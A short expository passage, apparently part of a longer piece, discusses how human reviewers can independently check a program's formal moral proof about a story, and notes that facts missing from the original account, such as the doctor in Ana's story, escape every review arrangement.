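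A reviewer's check on the final verdict is least independent when the reviewer also reads the proof. A proof that the man did wrong because he overrode his girlfriend's choice is valid and easy to follow, so a reviewer can easily overlook its loaded first premise. A reviewer who reads only the story and gives a verdict before seeing the program's is more likely to notice a problem. However, that reviewer makes the whole moral judgement unaided, and the program serves as a second opinion.

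None of these arrangements helps with a fact that the description leaves out. If Ana's account doesn't mention the doctor, the logical form won't either, and a careful reviewer who compares the two will correctly find that they match. To learn about the doctor, somebody has to ask the cyclist.
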